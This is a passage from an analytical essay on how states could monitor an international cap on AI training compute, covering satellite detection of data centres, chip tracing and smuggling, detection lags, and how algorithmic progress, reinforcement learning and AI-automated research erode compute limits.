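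But a government that expects sabotage can disperse its computers, protect them underground or keep copies of its model in several places. An attack on a data centre can interrupt training, but it does not destroy a finished model stored elsewhere or remove researchers' knowledge of a new method. The threat is most credible against a project that still depends on a few large, visible facilities.

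## The view that chips, power and buildings give a large training run away

Hardware needs largely determine how hard an AI project is to hide. Frontier training uses scarce chips, more electricity than most buildings consume, and cooling equipment that usually has to stand outdoors. Another state can observe much of this from outside, without permission, using its own satellites, signals intelligence and other monitoring tools, which arms-control specialists call national technical means.

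For this reason, Katzke and Futerman doubt that a superintelligence project could stay secret. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) more cautiously suggest that rivals probably have good visibility into frontier training as long as it needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

### From compute to megawatts

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and by the length of the run. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about a fifth of the peak 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a run of 10^26 FLOP then needs

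10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that to 1.4 kW per chip, so the run draws about 45 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a similar figure per chip, with 100,000 H100s drawing about 130 MW.

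Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, ranked Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical cost of a data centre, including its chips, at $30 billion per gigawatt.

| Training run | Chips for 90 days | Power | Share of Colossus 2's power | Approximate cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
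| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 0.5% | $135 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | 5% | $1.4 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | 48% | $13.5 billion |

A state that secretly trained a model at 10^27 FLOP on this schedule would need a site half the size of the world's largest. At 10^25 FLOP, it would need a power supply closer to that of a large office building.

The power figures depend on the schedule and the chips. Over a full year, a 10^26 run needs only about 8,000 chips and 11 MW, though the rival then has four times as long to notice. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much performance per watt each year. At that rate, a run that draws 45 MW on H100s would draw less than 10 MW on chips a little over three years newer. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects the same trend at a single site in Nebraska, where computing capacity should rise from 199,000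 to 904,000 H100-equivalents (H100e, the number of H100s that would match its performance) between September 2026 and the third quarter of 2028. Over the same period, the power available to the site's computers should rise only from 237 to 395 MW. A government that used power to detect large runs would have to keep lowering its threshold.

### What satellites and permits reveal

Epoch AI's work is the best public evidence of how much an outsider can measure. Its researchers find candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate the power available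 to the computers. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit specified.

Other estimates are less exact. When Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with another figure, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI expects a typical power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 450 MW would probably have between about 320 and 630 MW. That is precise enough to distinguish a site sized for a 10^27 run from one sized for 10^26, but not to show that a site is 20% over a limit. Larger errors occur when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch AI first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 GW because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling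 towers.

Construction gives early warning. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite show builders clearing land and putting up walls. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that very large projects take from just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Colossus 2 took 12 months, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* tracks a site in Alabama whose estimated computing capacity was still zero. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites blurred colours on the cooling fans and cars parked at the doors as signs that two buildings had started operating. If a breach required a new site of this kind, the rival could have a year or more of warning before training began.

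Such warning is useful only for sites that somebody is watching. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. In data from 2025, it had located the facilities that housed only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. The two measures differ slightly, but the increase suggests that much of the gap in coverage is due to limited effort rather than the limits of satellite imagery. A government with its own satellites and a reason to look would probably find more.

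Most sites in the database are in the United States, where local governments publish air-quality and building permits. Permits are often harder to find elsewhere, and Chinese substations are commonly housed in plain rectangular buildings. Epoch AI nevertheless measured Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Huawei had apparently made no effort to disguise, in November 2026 and estimated its computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Beijing can check satellite images of American sites against permits, company statements and local news, while Washington must rely more on the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as an independent check because public listings of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy.

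### How small a site outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, if nobody has tried to hide them. The computers for a 10 MW site fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the site normally needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-metre building stands out. Smaller sites are harder to detect because at 1 MW the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits in a shipping container.

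The 10 MW figure is based on a single open-source study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

On these figures, a 90-day run at 10^26 FLOP is large enough to find, but one at 10^25 is too small. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would prohibit training above a stated amount of compute. Two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. Satellites could help to enforce the 10^27 limits, but a state could exceed either of the lower limits at a site that Clymer's program would miss. An agreement with either of those lower limits would have to depend on tracking chips.

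Even above 10 MW, finding a data centre in a whole country is harder than recognising one in a picture. Suppose analysts screened 100,000 large buildings, ten of them undeclared data centres, using a program that caught all ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,010 buildings, and 99% of them would be false alarms. Analysts could eliminate many by checking power lines or waiting for better images, but each check takes time. Epoch AI warns that its own search may miss sites below 100 MW, and a 10^26 run needs 45 MW. Some larger sites also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data centres, for example, can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external fans. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

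A government that broke a limit would also try to avoid notice. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out a hidden one. Such a site could complete a run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The evidence that outsiders would notice a run is therefore much stronger at 10^27 FLOP than at 10^26.

Repeated satellite passes would help less than the same number of independent checks. A building that looked like a warehouse in January will probably look like one in June, so grim trigger's stricter requirement applies, which is a 56% chance of detection at the outset rather than 11% per round. Combining methods that fail for different reasons, such as satellite imagery and human sources, should raise the odds of detection more than repeated passes would.

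### Counting chips

Tracing chips could reveal a project whose buildings look ordinary from above. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only manufacturer of the most advanced lithography machines. With so few suppliers, an investigator can start with production totals and try to trace the chips to their buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying individual owners, and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

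Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is loose because a million H100s are three times as many as the 10^27 run in the table requires. The million is also a worldwide total, and most of the missing chips may belong to small firms with nothing to hide.

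American enforcement of export controls is the closest real test of counting chips without Chinese cooperation. It shows how much an outsider can learn about hardware shipments that the buyers want to hide, although smuggling chips past the controls is not a defection.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They extrapolated from known cases, including one order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. In 2023, they had estimated even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, about one-eleventh of their later median.

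Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all China's compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or produced itself. On that basis, legal and domestic supply came to about 1.2 million H100e. Adding the smuggled chips brings China's total to between about 1.5 and 2.8 million, of which smuggled chips could make up anywhere from a fifth to more than half.

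H100e estimates are also an imperfect guide to what a country can train. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the unit measures peak calculations per second and leaves out memory and software, which affect how useful a chip is.

Customs records can show the scale of smuggling without showing where the chips are. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as consistent with smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, less than 0.5 per cent of the Malaysian trade gap.

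These estimates arrive late. Buyers of smuggled chips in 2024 waited weeks for delivery, but Grunewald and Fist did not publish their estimate of that year's total until June 2025, and Epoch AI did not publish its analysis of the Malaysian figures until September 2026. American officials may have known more, and sooner. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had only six export control officers covering East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing reportedly limited its investigations inside China. A better-funded effort could surely narrow the estimates, but it would face the same limits inside China.

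American sales records also don't cover the chips China makes for itself. For now it makes relatively few. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei produced two million AI chips in 2026, far above most estimates, they would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output. But the feasibility of a hidden run depends on the absolute number of chips. A state could reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days with 320,000 H100e, about a sixth of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025.

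### Estimates of covert projects

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, tries to quantify a hidden project. Under the plan, the United States and China would direct chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each would let the other help audit its compliance. Existing chips would be harder to control than new ones, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of them, mostly because they are in enormous data centres and the manufacturers keep customer records.

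The remaining fraction could still be large in absolute terms. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate for a Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before a deal. The effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence) before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The comment gives the median as 1.5 million H100e, almost five times what a 90-day run at 10^27 FLOP needs.

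That figure counts chips acquired and doesn't allow for the chance that the other side finds them later. Even at the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Google Omaha in 2028, 1.5 million H100e would draw more than 650 MW, so a project that ran them all at one site would be among the most conspicuous in the world. "Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard, and the United States could become suspicious well before it had proof. The estimate also assumes that the United States enforces the plan competently. The AI Futures Project says its staff had differing intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

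Neither the 98.5% figure nor the estimate of diverted chips gives the chance of discovering a project within a particular time. Koopmanschap and Barten rate methods by the size of site they can find and do not estimate a detection lag. The earlier calculations show what chance would be enough. If the contest had a 10% chance per quarter of ending for good, grim trigger needed a 17% chance of detection each quarter, or slightly better than even odds of discovery within a year. With false alarms in 5% of quarters, it needed 27% each quarter, or about 72% over the year. The chance of detecting a site of several hundred megawatts might well meet either requirement. The published evidence does not support a confident judgement on whether the chance of detecting a carefully hidden 45 MW site would.

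### What a visible building leaves uncertain

Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are calculating. Epoch AI has measured Google Omaha's cooling equipment, dated its construction and estimated its chips, but still marks Google DeepMind's use of the site as speculative. Epoch AI also says that AI companies' deals to rent computing from Amazon, Oracle and others are often secret, so even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it.

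The same chips can train a new model and answer questions for customers of an existing one, and a developer can do both at the same site. A 10^26 run lasting 90 days would occupy about a sixth of the capacity at Google Omaha. If those chips would otherwise have been serving customers, the site's power use might hardly change. This weakens another of Katzke and Futerman's claims, that verification could succeed because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. Their description would still fit a dedicated military complex.

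A large existing site could also exceed a limit quickly. If all 199,000 H100e at Omaha sustained the rate assumed above, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. A rival that had known about the site for years might not learn of the run until it was over. Construction is therefore a much less valuable warning when ordinary commercial growth has already provided the capacity than when a state has to build something new to break the limit.

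Work spread over several sites poses a related problem. Chips in a training run exchange large amounts of data, so developers usually keep them close together on very fast connections, which is one reason that frontier training produces such conspicuous buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that newer methods reduce the amount of data that has to move, so some training can run on more widely distributed hardware. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* takes the danger seriously enough to defend a limit on connection speeds between unmonitored clusters. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence.)

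Dividing a project among several sites can give a rival more chances to discover it, because each additional site needs chips, power and staff, any of which could expose it. If each of five sites had an independent 20% chance of discovery in a year, the rival would have a 67% chance of finding at least one. But finding a single small site might not prove much. MIRI observes that the site's operators could deny doing anything prohibited, and the rival would have to show that the site belonged to a larger project.

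### Lags for a site, a run and a breach

A government that wants to retaliate for a breach of a training cap has to establish that a capable site exists, that a large training run took place there, and that the run exceeded the cap. At each step, the evidence is weaker and takes longer to appear. The lags below are inferences from evidence on construction, chips and power, since nobody has measured them for a hidden project.

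| What the rival must establish | What it can observe from outside | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|
| A large site exists | Cleared land, buildings, cooling equipment, substations | A year or more of advance warning for a new site in the open; no reliable limit for a small or hidden one |
| A large training run is under way | Working fans and high power use, which commercial services also produce | Possibly longer than the run itself, which could take from two weeks to three months |
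| The run breaks the limit | A rough estimate of chips, speed and duration | The length of the run plus the time needed to learn its purpose; perhaps never without inside information |

Measurement errors make a breach near the limit hard to prove. Suppose observers correctly conclude that a site spent 90 days on one training run, and their best estimate is that it used 32,000 chips at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, or 10^26 FLOP in total. If the chip count could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way and the chips might have sustained twice the assumed speed, the true total could be between 0.7 × 10^26 and 2.8 × 10^26. Under a cap of 10^26, the site could have complied fully or exceeded the cap nearly threefold. Observers could detect a tenfold breach with evidence this imprecise, but a 50% breach would remain open to dispute.

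The wording of the agreement can shorten the last step. War on the Rocks considers a US–China agreement that would require each country to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. An undeclared run far above that size would be a breach whatever its purpose, so the rival would still have to show that the run had taken place, but not what the model was for.

Whether a threat to retaliate can work depends partly on these lags. With a 10% chance per quarter that the contest ends for good, grim trigger could deter cheating with a detection lag of up to four quarters. A 90-day run followed by six months of intelligence work would take three quarters, so the threat could still deter it. With a 25% chance per quarter, the limit was two quarters, so the same investigation would finish too late. If the cheat first had to build a conspicuous new site, the investigation could start during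 construction and might finish before the run did. If the run used an existing commercial data centre, the investigation might not begin until somebody noticed the finished model.

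## How algorithmic progress weakens compute as a measure

The time it takes to detect a large training run matters only as long as building a dangerous model requires one. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP that rules out a system today may permit it two years from now. Most researchers think the compute required is falling quickly, but their estimates range from a factor of about 3 a year to a factor of about 60.

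### How researchers measure efficiency

If one model needs 10^25 FLOP and a later one performs equally well with 2 × 10^24, efficiency has risen fivefold. Such gains are usually called algorithmic progress, which is slightly misleading because they can come from better training data as well as from better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may account for most of the gains.

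Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the performance target chosen. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easier target makes algorithms look less important, because an early method can reach it with a little more compute. An early method might need an impossible amount of compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all of the improvement then seems to come from algorithms.

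Some researchers choose a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. This method is simple, but each trend line may depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 240 million. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Their results are less erratic but depend on the statistical model's assumptions, such as that all developers have equally good software at any given date.

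### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the older standard figure, used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight to nine months, or fell roughly threefold a year. The study covered only pre-training, when a language model learns from a large body of text. It attributed 60% to 95% of recent performance gains to greater compute rather than better algorithms. Researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that differences between developers bias the estimate, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

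Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its software b:

C = k ln F + b.

The constant k measures how much capability increases with extra compute. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But using Llama 2 alone gave an annual factor of 4, using Llama 3.1 alone gave 20, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1 to 50.

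MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how soon developers can match an existing model with less compute. It tracks the model that used the least compute at each level of a benchmark index from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. In the discussion under the paper, one reader objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their ability, might be driving the result. Excluding both lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. MIRI's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2-fold and 200-fold.

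Newer estimates still differ. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in October 2026 into a figure for algorithmic progress of about 2.5x a year. That figure gives the most weight to the compute needed to run a model, which can fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

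| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64, in a later reanalysis |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, at the frontier | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200, around an overall estimate of 20 |
| Epoch AI | A judgement covering all stages of training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
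| Tadepalli | Mainly running a model | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The rate of algorithmic progress a treaty should assume depends on whether anyone has already built what the treaty is meant to prevent. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is achievable and can often use existing models to create training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A cap at that level would forbid runs whose results developers can already study, which favours the catch-up figures. If the cap were above today's largest runs, a cheat would be pursuing a capability nobody had demonstrated, so the lower frontier figures would probably be a better guide.

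### What happens to a limit of 10^26 FLOP

If efficiency improves r-fold each year, a system that needs 10^26 FLOP when a treaty begins will need 10^26/r^t FLOP after t years. The table uses the earlier assumptions about H100 speed and power, under which a 90-day run at 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 chips and 45 MW. The last column gives the time until the system needs less than 10 MW. Satellites can reliably find undisguised sites above that size.

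| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after two years | Chips for a 90-day run | Time until the site needs under 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 16 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 | 4 months |

A fixed compute cap only delays a capability, because algorithmic progress eventually lets a state build the forbidden system without exceeding the cap. A system that initially needs 10^27 FLOP comes within a 10^26 FLOP cap after about 25 months if algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, 15 months at 6-fold and 7 months at 60-fold. Even with perfect monitoring, the state's rival would find no violation to punish.

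Lowering the cap preserves its purpose but makes it harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous training could move to small, unmonitored clusters, and that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough. Under the assumptions used here, one H100 performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. A system that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would need only that much after about nine years if algorithmic progress cut the requirement by a factor of 3 each year, six years at a factor of 6, or two and a half years at a factor of 60. No known trend guarantees that progress will continue that far.

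A lower cap would also affect many more people. A cap of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an openly available Chinese model from September 2025 that took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, took about 28 times as much compute as a cap of 2.8 × 10^22 would allow. Nine H100s fit in two ordinary servers, so inspectors would have to check universities and small companies as well as the leading laboratories. The million or so chips that may remain unaccounted for worldwide could support more than 100,000 nine-chip training runs at once.

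Governments could license ordinary projects above the cap, but somebody would then have to examine each application and check that the project did what it claimed. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year and the cap were revised only annually, a cap that matched the dangerous capability in January would be six times too high by December. More frequent revisions would give the two governments more occasions to disagree about the rate of progress, and published estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

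Even the correct average rate of algorithmic progress would not show what a particular laboratory could do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute developers needed for a given capability differed by a factor of up to 61, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period it studied. Its analysis excludes the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If differences that large persist, a rival that measured a training run's compute perfectly could still badly misjudge the resulting model's capability.

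### Gains that depend on scale

The calculations so far apply the same yearly gain to runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. Combining them produced a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, well below the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for some innovations they had not tested, the total was still less than 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study implied a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

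Gundlach and colleagues found a possible explanation when they compared designs at different scales. The LSTM, a design common in language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017, needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers brought a 352-fold efficiency gain. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain they could explain, which was 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

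If most progress comes from using a few good designs at ever larger scales, a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Without the two scale-dependent changes, the estimated remaining gain is a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, or about 9% a year. At that rate, a system that needed 10^26 FLOP would still need 8.4 × 10^25 two years later, so a fixed cap would remain useful for much longer.

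However, 9% is better treated as a low estimate than as a forecast. It doesn't allow for another discovery as important as the Transformer, which could bring a large gain at the permitted scale as soon as developers adopted it. It also omits reasoning models and most improvements in data. Epoch AI points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data may explain more easily than scale. The largest experiment used only about 10^18 FLOP, and the extrapolation to 2023 extends to more than ten thousand times that amount.

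### Whether better algorithms hide a breach

AI Frontiers warned about unseen algorithms. How well these would hide a defection depends on whether the agreement limits compute or capability. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is a breach, and a better algorithm would not reduce the number of chips that run needs, though it may make the run unnecessary. If the agreement limits capability instead, a state with a better algorithm could breach it at a site too small to find.

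A secret algorithm would also be more valuable on a large cluster than on a small one. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a company able to match a leading model with few chips could build a far better one with many. They therefore expect the most powerful systems to keep needing large, conspicuous facilities. The need for such facilities helps with monitoring if a government fears that its rival will build the world's best system. It helps much less if the government fears that its rival will reach a fixed threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks, because the rival can do so without having the best system.

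The search for new algorithms may be visible, since researchers can't always identify a good one from small experiments. If an innovation's benefits grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, a small test can make a major advance look minor. The opposite mistake is also common. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A laboratory without much compute would struggle to tell which innovations work at large scale.

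But even a large experiment can use too few chips for satellites to detect. A test using 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of the cap, would occupy about 320 H100s for 90 days. A hundred such tests would use as much compute as one run at the cap, yet a rule about single runs would allow all of them. The parties could limit total research compute instead, but they would then have to inspect how laboratories divide their chips between experiments and customers. The need for experiments therefore makes a secret research programme larger and more expensive, but not necessarily easy to detect.

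### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

Both sides of this argument cite DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests despite its apparently low cost. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek attributed this partly to advances in algorithmic design.

Amodei replied that R1 was about what to expect from a company catching up. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of an OpenAI system, though it published no evidence. Goldstein and Salib add that OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a few weeks before R1 appeared, so the best known Chinese model was still a generation behind.

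The estimates of algorithmic progress offer a partial check on Amodei's explanation. OpenAI released a preview of o1 about four months before R1. In that time, the trend alone would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 at Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, 2.2 at Epoch AI's tenfold, and 3.9 at MIRI's sixtyfold. A larger saving would need another explanation, such as copying or unusually good engineering. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute o1 took, so outsiders cannot measure the saving.

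R1 is good evidence that a company with fewer chips can come close to the leaders within months, but weaker evidence that it could secretly overtake them, because DeepSeek was following a model that already existed. The episode also suggests that even if a treaty's cap stopped both countries from training larger models, cheaper versions of existing ones would soon follow.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

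Most estimates of algorithmic progress mainly concern pre-training. Developers increasingly improve a model after pre-training through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces the approaches that succeed. They also use more compute on each question during inference (running the trained model).

These methods can replace a great deal of pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models were roughly 10 times as compute-efficient as conventional models on science and mathematics benchmarks. On such tests, a reasoning model that used 10^25 FLOP could match a conventional model that used 10^26. At 3 times a year, algorithmic progress would take about two years to produce the same gain. Individual improvements after pre-training have typically raised performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the compute would.

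A cap on pre-training alone would miss much of what makes a model capable. A developer could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and the same amount in reinforcement learning, staying under a cap of 10^26 but using 1.8 × 10^26 in total. Drafters could close that gap by counting every stage of training, but they would have to decide whether to include the compute that other models used to generate the training data. The total would also be hard to verify, because a model attempting practice problems uses chips in much the same way as one answering customers.

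A cap on training does not limit inference. One reader of MIRI's analysis pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the benchmark index with reasoning mode on and 41 with it off. A government with a legal model and a large data centre could therefore get better results by giving the model more time to reason. This approach works particularly well for goals that need only a few excellent answers, such as finding a flaw in an enemy's network.

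Unlike extra training, extra inference costs the user money on every task. MIRI considers this a minor obstacle to catastrophic misuse and cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A critic of MIRI's analysis replied that the cost does matter for most economically useful work. Both can be right, because a training cap might prevent a country from using its best AI throughout the economy while doing little to stop its intelligence service from using it on a few targets.

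### Research by AI systems

AI systems could also speed up algorithmic progress by doing the research themselves. A country might then advance much faster using data centres it already had, and its rival would get no warning from new construction. Suppose that automation doubled the pace by fitting two years of progress into one, so that the compute needed for a given system fell by a factor of 9 each year instead of 3. After two years, a system that had needed 10^26 FLOP would need about 1.2 × 10^24 instead of 1.1 × 10^25.

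Tadepalli models how this process might sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI would have to take over more research tasks and do them with less compute. If AI became more efficient but could not take over further tasks, the work that only people could do would slow progress. Progress would also slow if AI took over more tasks without becoming more efficient, because the same chips would have to do more kinds of work.

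Each condition depends on whether doubling the total research effort at least doubles the benefit. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in efficiency (0.92 in natural logarithms) by the growth in research staff (0.86). The result, 1.07, means that each doubling of effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The equivalent figure for taking over tasks is 3.45. Both figures exceed the threshold of 1, but the one for efficiency barely does, and its 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52.

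When Tadepalli varied all the inputs, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this does not mean there is a 49% chance of runaway progress, because the data are weak and the model is incomplete. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which might slow progress considerably, and the possibility that AI could choose research directions better than any person, which might speed it up. Epoch AI thinks compute shortages make a runaway acceleration less likely but do not rule it out.

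Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI progress should focus on algorithmic efficiency. At his central estimate, reducing its growth by about 6% would be enough to prevent a self-sustaining acceleration in the model. A treaty could hardly enforce such a small change, because efficiency gains produce nothing as visible as a chip shipment or a cooling tower, and published estimates of their growth rate are uncertain by far more than 6%.

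AI laboratories report that automation of their own research is increasing quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals. Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

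These figures measure who does the work, not how fast the models improve. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is based on the method of Ho and colleagues, has shown no comparable jump. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This steady trend is evidence against automation having dramatically accelerated progress by September 2026. Automation might still have had an effect, since AI assistance could be making up for research problems getting harder.

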